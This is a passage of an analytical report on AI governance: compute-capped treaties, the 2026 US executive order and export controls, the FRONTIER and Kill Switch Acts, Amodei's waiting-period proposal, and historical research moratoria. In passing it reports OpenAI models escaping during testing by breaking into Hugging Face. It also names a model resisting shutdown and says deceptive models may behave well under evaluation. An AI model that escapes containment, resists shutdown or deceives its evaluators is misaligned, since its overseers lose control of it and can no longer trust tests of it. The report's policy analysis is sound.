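The third row includes R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. The treaty would let people keep using both models but forbid anyone to train another on that scale, whereas the bill's pause would not affect either model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be worse than setting it too low.

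An H100 performs up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and a training run might use half of that capacity. At that rate, a hidden cluster at the 16-chip limit would take roughly a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations and roughly two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. A hundred such clusters working together, with about $50 million worth of chips, could reach 10²⁴ in about a week. The rule therefore works only while it is hard to train one model across many separate sites.

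Research restrictions are the most contentious part of the proposal. Scher and colleagues call them "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability to about a third each year. If that continued, governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues expect enforcement to be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

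Critics could reply that a government which tracks chips, watches what people compute and interviews scientists has powerful tools for repression. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that without the treaty a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be worse. This argument should persuade someone who expects superintelligence within a few years. For anyone who doubts that it is coming soon, the treaty adds new surveillance powers to guard against a distant danger.

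The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They also want strong protection against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. The council governing the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members, would judge whether these conditions had been met. The 2025 statement did not specify who would judge. It would be difficult to show that a method works on superintelligence while building anything close to it is banned. Weakened bacteria gave the scientists at Asilomar a way around the same difficulty, but Scher and colleagues offer no equivalent for AI.

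They also admit that governments do not yet want such a treaty. They propose starting with less demanding steps, such as sharing information, and adding restrictions as political support grows.

### Could governments still impose a halt later?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments that are not ready for a halt and wait until the danger is clearer may by then be unable to impose one. Barnett, who also co-wrote the treaty, published the paper in August and sorts the obstacles by how hard they would be to reverse.

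AI chips are spreading through ordinary sales and smuggling. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in large data centres that are easy to find, but a halt could fail if someone hid even a small share that was big enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett thinks chips would be difficult to recover once they had spread widely. New ones should be much easier to track, because so few factories can make them.

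Better training methods are almost impossible to reverse once researchers know them. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, the computation needed to train a model would fall from 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁴ in about two years, and at the higher rate in less than seven months. Because the estimates vary so widely, governments cannot know how long any fixed limit would work. Companies and smaller groups are also publishing ways to train a single model across many sites, which would weaken the limit on clusters.

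The most serious obstacle to a pause would be a dangerous model that already existed. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. A government can prevent training by monitoring large data centers, but once the model exists, it may have to monitor every small cluster that could run a copy. The company also could not prove that it had deleted the model, because training leaves many copies on different machines and the files are easy to move. Those for the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

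The remaining obstacles are political. People and businesses may come to depend on AI, investors have staked money on further progress, and the companies are gaining influence. Major powers may also refuse to let inspectors into military sites. Barnett considers some of these obstacles reversible and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

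The argument is strongest on existing models, because software can be copied even after its developers stop work. No earlier case in which governments or scientists halted a technology had quite this problem. A half-built reactor can stand idle for decades, and an embryologist who stops work leaves nothing that a stranger can copy.

Barnett's argument is weaker on timing. He gives no date or probability and says that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. That is a reason for caution, but it also means that no evidence could show there was still plenty of time left. He also defines dangerous models broadly, including any that could substantially help to build a harmful successor. Sanders and Casar already say that AI models can automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, such a model may already exist, and by Barnett's reasoning a halt on training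 alone would come too late.

His recommendations are more modest than a halt. He wants governments to track AI chips, require new chips to report their location, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, pay for research on monitoring, and make companies report what their models can do. Most of these measures would also help a government that wanted only to license AI, so even people who oppose a pause could find them worthwhile.

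One of Barnett's recommendations could work against the others. He suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent computing power from large cloud companies, which would keep the chips in a few places and make them easier to find. But this would also give more business to some of the largest technology companies, and he lists the growing influence of AI companies among the things that could make a halt impossible.

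## Government approval for advanced AI models, and the case against requiring it

In 2026 nobody in the United States needed a licence to train or release an AI model, and President Trump's executive order on AI did not authorise one. That June his administration nonetheless forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for almost three weeks and persuaded OpenAI to hold back another. Proposals to replace this arrangement range from published safety plans to a government power to block models before release. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further, with a pause and a permanent prohibition.

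### Voluntary testing under the June 2026 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework based on it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for that decision while a model is in development, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

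The 30 days come before the release to those partners, and the order sets no waiting period before public release. The aim is for hospitals, banks and utilities to find and fix their weaknesses before criminals get a similar tool. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. This is a permissive way to handle a dangerous technology, since it protects what the model might attack without restricting the model itself. It suits defense against hacking because engineers can often patch software quickly. It would do much less against a model that helped someone make a biological virus, and the government's test does not cover biology.

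Drafts of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days. A Mondaq legal analysis (2026) calls the cut to 30 days the most significant change in the final version, and a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

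The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer covers only that section, so the government could still restrict a model under another law, and it did so ten days later.

### Innovation, China and the internet of the 1990s

Opponents of mandatory approval argue that delays are harmful when AI companies are closely matched. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that even Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants more regulation, calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A 90-day review could therefore erase a company's lead if its rivals did not face the same review. If every company faced it, their order would stay much the same, and the delay would mostly hurt customers,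 who would wait longer for better tools.

Chinese companies would not have to wait for U.S. approval, and Amodei puts the American lead over them at rarely more than six to twelve months. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that release limits could slow American innovation and let Chinese rivals win, both in developing models and in selling them abroad.

The argument about development is weaker than the one about sales. A developer can train its next model while officials examine the finished one, so a 30-day review would shorten the American lead by 30 days in total, not 30 days for every model. But a foreign business that loses an American model overnight has a good reason to switch to a Chinese one that it can download and run itself.

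Opponents of licensing usually cite the early internet as a precedent. In 1996 Congress protected online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. The following year the Clinton administration published a framework for electronic commerce, in which it recommended that the private sector lead and that governments avoid undue restrictions. Anyone could start an online business without asking permission, and American companies came to dominate the industry.

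Requiring approval for thousands of small websites would have been absurd, because most could do little harm. But only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a rule limited to them would keep out few newcomers. In another example of Collingridge's dilemma, the permissive approach to the web also left privacy and security problems that governments were still trying to correct decades later, when billions of people depended on the services.

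The policy of the 1990s was not wholly permissive either. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which for years it classed as a munition, so Netscape offered foreign users a weakened version of its web browser. Strong encryption spread abroad anyway, partly because programmers in other countries wrote their own, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions. Those controls failed because people could copy the software. A government can more easily withdraw an AI model that runs only on its developer's computers, as the events of June 2026 showed.

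### The June restrictions and the claim of a de facto licence

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable. Americans lost access too, probably because Anthropic had no quick way to tell them from foreign users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

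OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 models, but on 26 June it released them only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked for the limited release. RANE reports that OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing. He first made the case in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and returned to it in October on the legal site Lawfare. Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner points out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders therefore do not know which models it covers, who has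 access to it, or whether it stops a company from sharing a model with foreign governments.

Conner's description fits what happened in June, when a company needed the government's agreement to sell its product. His claim about the framework is harder to test because both episodes took place before agencies had finished it. They show what the government can do to a company without the framework.

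Export controls also give every developer a reason to volunteer. The legal site Mondaq had already predicted that participation might become nearly compulsory, since a company that refused could attract security scrutiny and damage its reputation. Just Security, another legal site, had argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit scheme unless a statute supported it. The government got much the same result without a permit scheme by using existing export-control law.

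A true licensing regime would have treated the companies better. Applicants to Britain's HFEA can read the tests in the Act and know who will decide, whereas in June no published rule set out what Anthropic's or OpenAI's models had to pass. Axios calls the case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy". Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and said the government had not hired the experts it needed, according to PYMNTS.

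Critics on the right see a similar danger. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that if a laboratory needs officials' approval before it can earn revenue from a model, those officials can extract concessions, including over what the model may say. It compares this power to the Chinese government's veto over AI products. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats.

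He accepts, however, that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by courts. Those safeguards would also answer much of the institute's objection, because an official who has to publish reasons and defend them before a judge is less able to bargain in private.

### Disclosure and audits without prior approval

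Several governments require developers to disclose risks but don't require them to get permission first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Between them, the state measures rely on published information, outside audits and incident reports.

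An audit of this kind usually checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan. A company with a weak plan could pass, although it would have to publish it. The state can penalise a company that breaks the rules, but by then the model may already be on sale.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

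Under the Act, a developer can still release a general-purpose model without waiting for the Commission's approval, so the Act is not a licensing system for these models. It does require checks before sale for some high-risk uses, such as certain medical devices, but those checks apply to the product built for that use.

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

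The Commission therefore has a clear legal power to remove a model from sale, whereas the American government had to improvise one from export rules in June. But the Commission can act only after the developer has decided to release the model, and it cannot recall a downloadable model from people who have already copied it.

### Bills that would let the American government stop a model

In the United States, the most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and imposes heavier duties on larger companies.

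| Company | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a covered model | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit |
| Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Also hire an independent verifier |

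The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the verifiers who examine AI companies to hold a licence from the Commerce Department. A verifier could see a company's unredacted records and would have to report at least every six months on whether its safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Developers could still release models without government approval.

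A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary can renew a final order only after a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

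On 23 July, the same day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced H.R. 9917, which proposes a different power. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. If the Department of Homeland Security found that a serious incident had occurred, it could order a shutdown, and a company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

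Anthropic circulated its own draft to lawmakers in October. The News International reports that under that draft, only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has happened, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in losses or a model resisting shutdown | Imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act |
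| Examiner | Licensed private verifiers | Department of Homeland Security | Evaluators on a Commerce Department register |
| Who can block | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of homeland security | A federal judge |
| Deadline | Verifier reports within 72 hours | Company has 48 hours to object, and the department has 5 days to reply | Evaluator reports within 72 hours |
| If the government does nothing | The order lapses after 45 or 90 days | The order stands | The model stays in use |

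Reporters have noted that Anthropic's threshold is high, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary stop a model and the company contest the order afterwards, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a judge before it can stop the model. Anthropic's approach would protect a company from a repeat of June, but it could delay a shutdown by days in an emergency.

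The FRONTIER Act would also restrain the government, because its procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Officials might still restrict a model by giving another reason, such as keeping it from foreign users.

The Kill Switch Act has a large gap because its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI was testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face, so the government might have had no power to order a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required the company to report the escape within 72 hours as a loss of control. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on an online forum, notes that the FRONTIER Act would let officials see many small incidents but act only on very large ones. Officials who saw several similar escapes could not order a company to slow down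 unless they found that a catastrophe was imminent.

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds will also become outdated. As training methods improve, equally capable models will need less computing power and could fall outside the Act, because officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell would also escape the verifier, since the strictest duties depend on revenue as well as spending.

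The American AI Security Act gives the government 30 days to review a model, with one extension. The effect of such a deadline depends on what happens when officials miss it. If the model is approved automatically, as drug trials are in the United States, a short-staffed agency will let dangerous models through. But if it is refused automatically, the same agency can halt an industry without deciding to, as happened to federally funded IVF research when there was no Ethics Advisory Board to review it.

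Like the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, these bills will probably lapse in early January 2027, and Trump could veto any that their sponsors reintroduce.

### Federal law and the states

A federal law could also preempt, or override, the states' rules. Some Republicans first tried to do this without creating federal rules to replace them. They tried and failed to attach an "AI moratorium", a halt on state regulation, to bills that Congress had to pass (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*).

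Trump then signed an order on 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to act against state AI laws. The order also asked White House advisers to seek a single national framework from Congress, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Trump had written that there "must be only One Rulebook" and complained about 50 states taking part in approvals (National Law Review's *Trump's December Surprise Takes Aim at State AI Laws* (2025)). State lawmakers in both parties said they would keep passing AI laws, according to Axios, and Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to block federal funding for the order.

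Later proposals have offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would have preempted some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the preemption would have covered state rules on training, evaluation and the conditions for releasing frontier models.

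OpenAI published a plan the same week. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes it as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the main state laws into federal law and then bar states from adding to them.

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and its sponsors name measures in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and decide what their own agencies buy. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, said he prefers uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork".

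Completing one set of forms instead of several would save a modest amount of money for now, because the state laws on frontier models are few and fairly similar. The harm from preemption could be greater, because states could no longer respond if Congress passed a weak law and then failed to update it. Democrats have resisted preemption before, which makes a deal that includes it harder to reach in the next Congress.

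### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026) published an outline for federal legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He wants AI development to slow down enough for safety work to keep up.

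Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, summarises his five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent experts would test models, and the government could block any that it judged unsafe.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the access of an employee.
- A powerful new model would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before it could help to build more advanced ones.
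- Companies would have to meet safety standards before they could advance their models further.

Together, the second and fifth principles come close to a licence, and would be one if a company had to wait for the government's answer before proceeding.

The waiting period is the most original part. If each model speeds up work on its successor, progress could become too fast for people to follow. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it is used in that work, and a qualified agency could extend the period.

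With a 60-day wait, at most six generations of models a year could each help build the next, even if training took no time. With a 90-day wait, at most four could. The rule would barely affect a company that needs a year to produce a new generation, but it would restrict one whose models had cut that time to a few weeks. It would therefore cause the most delay when AI research is speeding up fastest.

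The company would not have to stop work during the wait, because it could keep using older models. This makes the rule much less disruptive than a pause, but also easier to evade. A company could describe a new model as a minor update, and inspectors would need detailed records to tell which model had written which piece of code.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The rule exempts safety research, and Amodei says the company may lengthen it. Fourteen days would allow as many as 26 generations a year, so for now the rule mainly shows that a company can follow one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

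### The critics of Amodei's plan

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic partly supports him, since a 60-day wait would allow six generations of models a year, far more than in recent years, and each could be much more capable than the last. An agency could extend the wait, but only if its staff recognised the danger within the first 60 to 90 days.

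Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, object to examining models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies might carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". In the first section's decision model, licensing can be worse than permission if the examiner misses most hazards.

This objection applies to some dangers more than others. An examiner can ask a model to break into a test network and see whether it succeeds. Testing whether a model would deceive its developers is much harder, because a deceptive model might behave well during the test. Approval based on hacking tests could therefore be useful, as long as nobody treats it as evidence that the model is safe in other ways.

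In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that reports and audits will have much effect. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law while keeping a separate policy for its own use. A company could treat federal risk assessments as paperwork in the same way.

Other critics distrust the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says much about controlling AI but doesn't address how to control the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest laboratories, which can afford the most lawyers, to write the rules and shut out competitors. The June restrictions make the first objection hard to dismiss. The second is weaker if the rules cover only companies spending billions of dollars, though those few companies would still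 have a strong interest in shaping them.

The sharpest criticism concerns Anthropic's lobbying. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that transparency was no longer enough, and that Congress should not preempt state laws without a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. The company's October draft would have overridden some state laws while allowing the government to block a model only if catastrophe was imminent. In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and should not weaken companies' liability for harm.

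Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, likes much of the essay but points out that the October draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted. He says the company's past lobbying is consistent with wanting as little democratic oversight as possible. Anthropic says the October draft matches its published framework, but the draft lacks the waiting period and the broader power to block unsafe models that Amodei now recommends. Amodei has promised to make legislation based on his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong federal bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic has to take a public position on it.

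## What the cases share and how far they apply to AI

Restrictions on the seven earlier technologies have lasted anywhere from seven months to more than seventy years.

| Case | Restriction and author | What it reached | Length | Exit condition | What ended it | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Voluntary halt, called by 11 American scientists | Two classes of experiment | 7 months, 1974–75 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Agreement on containment at Asilomar | Waited, then resumed |
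| Embryo research, Britain | Licensing law, Parliament | All work on embryos outside the body | Since the Act of 1990 | None | Still in force | Stayed in Britain |
| Embryo research, Germany | Criminal law, parliament | Destructive research and egg donation | Since the Act of 1990 | None | Still in force | Patients went abroad, and scientists imported stem cells |
| IVF research, United States | De facto funding halt, health department | Federal money | 13 years, 1980–93 | Review by a board that did not exist | Congress dropped the requirement | Private clinics |
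| Stem cells, United States | Funding limits, President Bush | Federal money for lines made after 9 August 2001 | 7½ years | None | President Obama revoked them | States, donors and foreign partners |
| Mitochondrial donation, United States | Budget clause, Congress | All clinical use, including private | Since December 2015 | Lapses each year unless renewed | Still in force | Mexico, Ukraine and elsewhere |
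| Heritable genome editing | Scientists' appeals and national bans | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Appeals since 2015 | Safety and broad public agreement, with no one to judge | Still in force | A secret experiment in China, then laboratory work at start-ups |
| Pathogen research, first pause | Funding pause, White House | Some influenza, SARS and MERS work | 3 years 2 months, 2014–17 | A new review policy | The health department adopted one | NIH exempted 10 of 21 projects |
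| Pathogen research, second pause | Funding pause, President Trump | 40 projects | Since May 2025 | Official guidance and a review body | No sign of an end by late November 2026 | Unknown |
| Nuclear power, United States | Licensing law, Congress | Every reactor | Since 1954 | None | Still in force | Coal and gas plants |
| Nuclear power, California | Moratorium, state legislature | New plants | Since 1976 | Federal approval of a way to dispose of waste | Still in force | Other sources of power |

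### Patterns and exceptions

The cases give only weak support to the idea that a halt ends soonest when someone has the job of producing the missing evidence. The scientists at Asilomar had learned little about the hazards in seven months, but they resumed their research because they could design weaker bacteria. The American government commissioned the missing evidence in 2014, and that pause still lasted more than three years.

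It mattered more whether the people who wanted to resume could meet the condition themselves. Molecular biologists could. A Californian electricity company cannot open a national nuclear waste store, and a tuberculosis researcher cannot appoint a federal review body. OpenAI's engineers could satisfy the company's own conditions in weeks, but under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, no company could speed up the government's hiring.

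When governments refused to fund research, scientists usually found money elsewhere. Patients paid for the work of fertility clinics, and California's voters approved funding for stem cell research. Researchers can't do this when nobody else will pay, and the suspended tuberculosis projects may struggle to find a sponsor. Outright bans also move work elsewhere if patients can travel. A ban on public funding would have little effect on frontier AI, because private investors already pay for it.

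Britain's experience suggests that licensing lasts when a legislature fixes the outer limit. The 14-day rule on embryo research has survived for more than 35 years, partly because only Parliament can change it. But for the first 25 years nobody could keep an embryo alive that long, so the rule hardly restricted scientists. Germany's parliament moved its cut-off date for imported stem cells after six years, once the older lines had become a handicap. Fixed limits seem to last until they start to hold back work, and a cap on the computing power used to train AI would do that immediately.

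Most of these rules have been hard to apply to borderline cases. Embryo models fall outside British embryo law, and NIH released almost half the projects it had first paused in 2014. Rules that cover a physical object have had the fewest gaps. British law covers human embryos whatever a scientist does with them, so it applied to genome editing without amendment. Rules that cover an outcome, such as a more transmissible virus, require people to predict the results of their work. Superintelligence is also an outcome. Training compute is easier to measure, which helps explain why so many AI proposals rely on it.

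### AI beside four earlier technologies

The best precedent for AI depends on how dangerous it is and what people need to build it. In RAND's comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, Vermeer concludes that nuclear controls are the best guide to AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor. The internet, which private standards bodies largely govern, is a better guide to AI that poses little risk. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer points to genetic engineering, where much of the governance came from scientists' shared norms.

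The same kind of model could become harder to control over time. Only a few companies can train a frontier model today, but if methods keep improving, a much smaller group may be able to build an equally capable one within a few years. Governments would then face the same problem that made their controls on encryption fail.

Those controls also did damage that outlasted them. Engineers had written weak "export-grade" encryption into technical standards as an option, and according to Vermeer, this contributed to security flaws that came to light as late as 2023 in a radio standard that public safety organisations use.

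Vermeer thought a moratorium on AI was unlikely to succeed unless people agreed on the risks. The scientists of 1974 worked in a small field and had a narrow technical question to settle. With genome editing, the ethical questions were harder, commercial interests were larger, and leading scientists disagreed over whether to halt the work.

He conceded that a serious incident might produce agreement on AI, but a pause would still need trusted organisations to turn that agreement into rules. The break-ins disclosed in July 2026 tested this on a modest scale. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work, but neither the industry nor Congress agreed on a wider halt.

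### Chips, copies and money

The strongest reason to think the precedents apply is that AI depends on specialised chips that only a few factories can make. Barnett adds that new chip-making processes have taken decades to mature, so a country cut off from the supply could not quickly replace it.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose building limits on computation into chips, tracking who buys them, and controlling their production and export. They concede that some of the hardware is not ready. One of the authors works for the campaign group PauseAI.

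Chips are a weaker chokepoint than embryos, however, partly because violations are harder to identify. A 15-day-old embryo is itself evidence of a crime, but an inspector at a busy data centre has to work out whether the chips are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. If states did not trust the monitoring, Barnett says, they could switch the chips off and let rivals check, but everyone would then lose the AI services those chips provide. Governments that expected a halt might also stockpile chips.

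AI is harder still to control because models are easy to copy. Pathogen research is the most similar of the seven cases in this respect, since a laboratory can recreate a virus from a published description. But that takes skill and equipment, whereas anyone with a model's files and a few suitable chips can run it. This is a good reason to intervene before training. Intervening later can still work if the developer keeps the model on its own computers, as Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable in June 2026 showed.

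The commercial stakes are also higher than in most of the earlier cases. Maas's 2022 essay on Verfassungsblog, a legal forum, lists conditions that have helped countries or companies give up a technology without an international agreement. The technology took a long time to develop, its reward was uncertain, and it produced nothing profitable along the way. Often one institution was in charge, or the public disliked the idea.

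Several AI companies compete to sell each generation of models. The public may now dislike AI, since most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted stricter limits on it. Large commercial stakes do not rule out licensing, as British IVF has become a large private market under a licensing system. But the HFEA began when IVF was still a small business, and AI developers would enter a licensing system with far more money already committed.

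### The speed of change

Regulators could move slowly on biology, but AI may leave them less time. Britain licensed its first clinic for mitochondrial donation eight years and four months after creating the legal power to allow the procedure. Barnett's lower estimate is that the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of more than 9,000 over the same period.

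Any fixed computation threshold would become outdated as AI models become more efficient. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a known standard of performance with less computation than before. The FRONTIER Act would not allow this, because officials could only raise its thresholds.

Rapid change also means that companies and people waiting for better tools lose more from a delay. Supporters of a pause see rapid change as a reason for one, because a regulator has little time to notice a mistake before the next generation of models arrives. Both arguments favour rules that officials can revise quickly, though such rules can also be abused.

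### What waiting and testing can reveal

Most of the earlier disputes concerned harm to patients, neighbours or a single family line. People also feared that recombinant DNA and altered pathogens might cause irreversible damage that spread worldwide. Advocates of an AI pause put AI in this group. Vermeer objects that scenarios of AI catastrophe are less detailed than those for nuclear war, and that the public has no AI equivalent of Hiroshima to look back on. The lack of detail makes the danger harder to estimate, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

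A larger possible disaster strengthens the case for caution, though not always for waiting. In the first section's decision model, waiting beats going ahead if qpL > B, where q is the chance that the wait reveals a hazard. A huge loss L might seem to make up for a tiny q. But the model assumes that going ahead is a good bet on average, so pL must be smaller than (1−p)V. Together the two conditions require

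q > B ÷ ((1−p)V).

With B = 10 and V = 100, q has to exceed about 0.1 however large the disaster is. If going ahead isn't worth the risk and people would learn almost nothing by waiting, a ban is better than a pause in the model.

The value of a pause depends largely on what researchers could learn during it. They could study existing models and improve their safeguards, as OpenAI did during its two-week halt. Sceptics reply that the hazards of much stronger systems will appear only when someone builds them. The history of recombinant DNA supports both sides, since some of the reassuring evidence was available before the halt ended and some came only from using the technique. An AI pause would probably reveal flaws in containment, but would probably not show how systems far beyond today's would behave.

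Licensing depends instead on d, the share of hazards that an examiner catches. Al Ramiah and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where regulators have accident records and know how aircraft fail. They would rather limit computing power, because tests for dangerous abilities cannot reveal failures that nobody has thought of.

But a compute limit applies to safe and unsafe models alike. If governments use it as a ban, it works like an examiner who refuses every application, with d = 1 and f = 1. With the first section's numbers, the ban avoids an expected loss of 50 but gives up 95 in benefits and costs 3 to run, a net loss of 48. A limit makes more sense as a trigger for closer examination, in which case the outcome again depends on the examiner.

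Better science could help examiners judge whether a model is safe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to extract the algorithms inside a neural network and prove mathematically that they meet safety requirements. This is still a research agenda, so for now examiners can judge a model's hacking ability much more reliably than they can judge whether it would deceive its developers.

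### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

None of the seven cases depended on trust between hostile states. A better precedent for a pause between rivals is the halt to nuclear weapons tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* dates the superpowers' halt from November 1958 to September 1961.

Fear of radioactive fallout had made nuclear testing unpopular. In 1954 a 15-megaton American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The three countries carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, just after finishing a long series.

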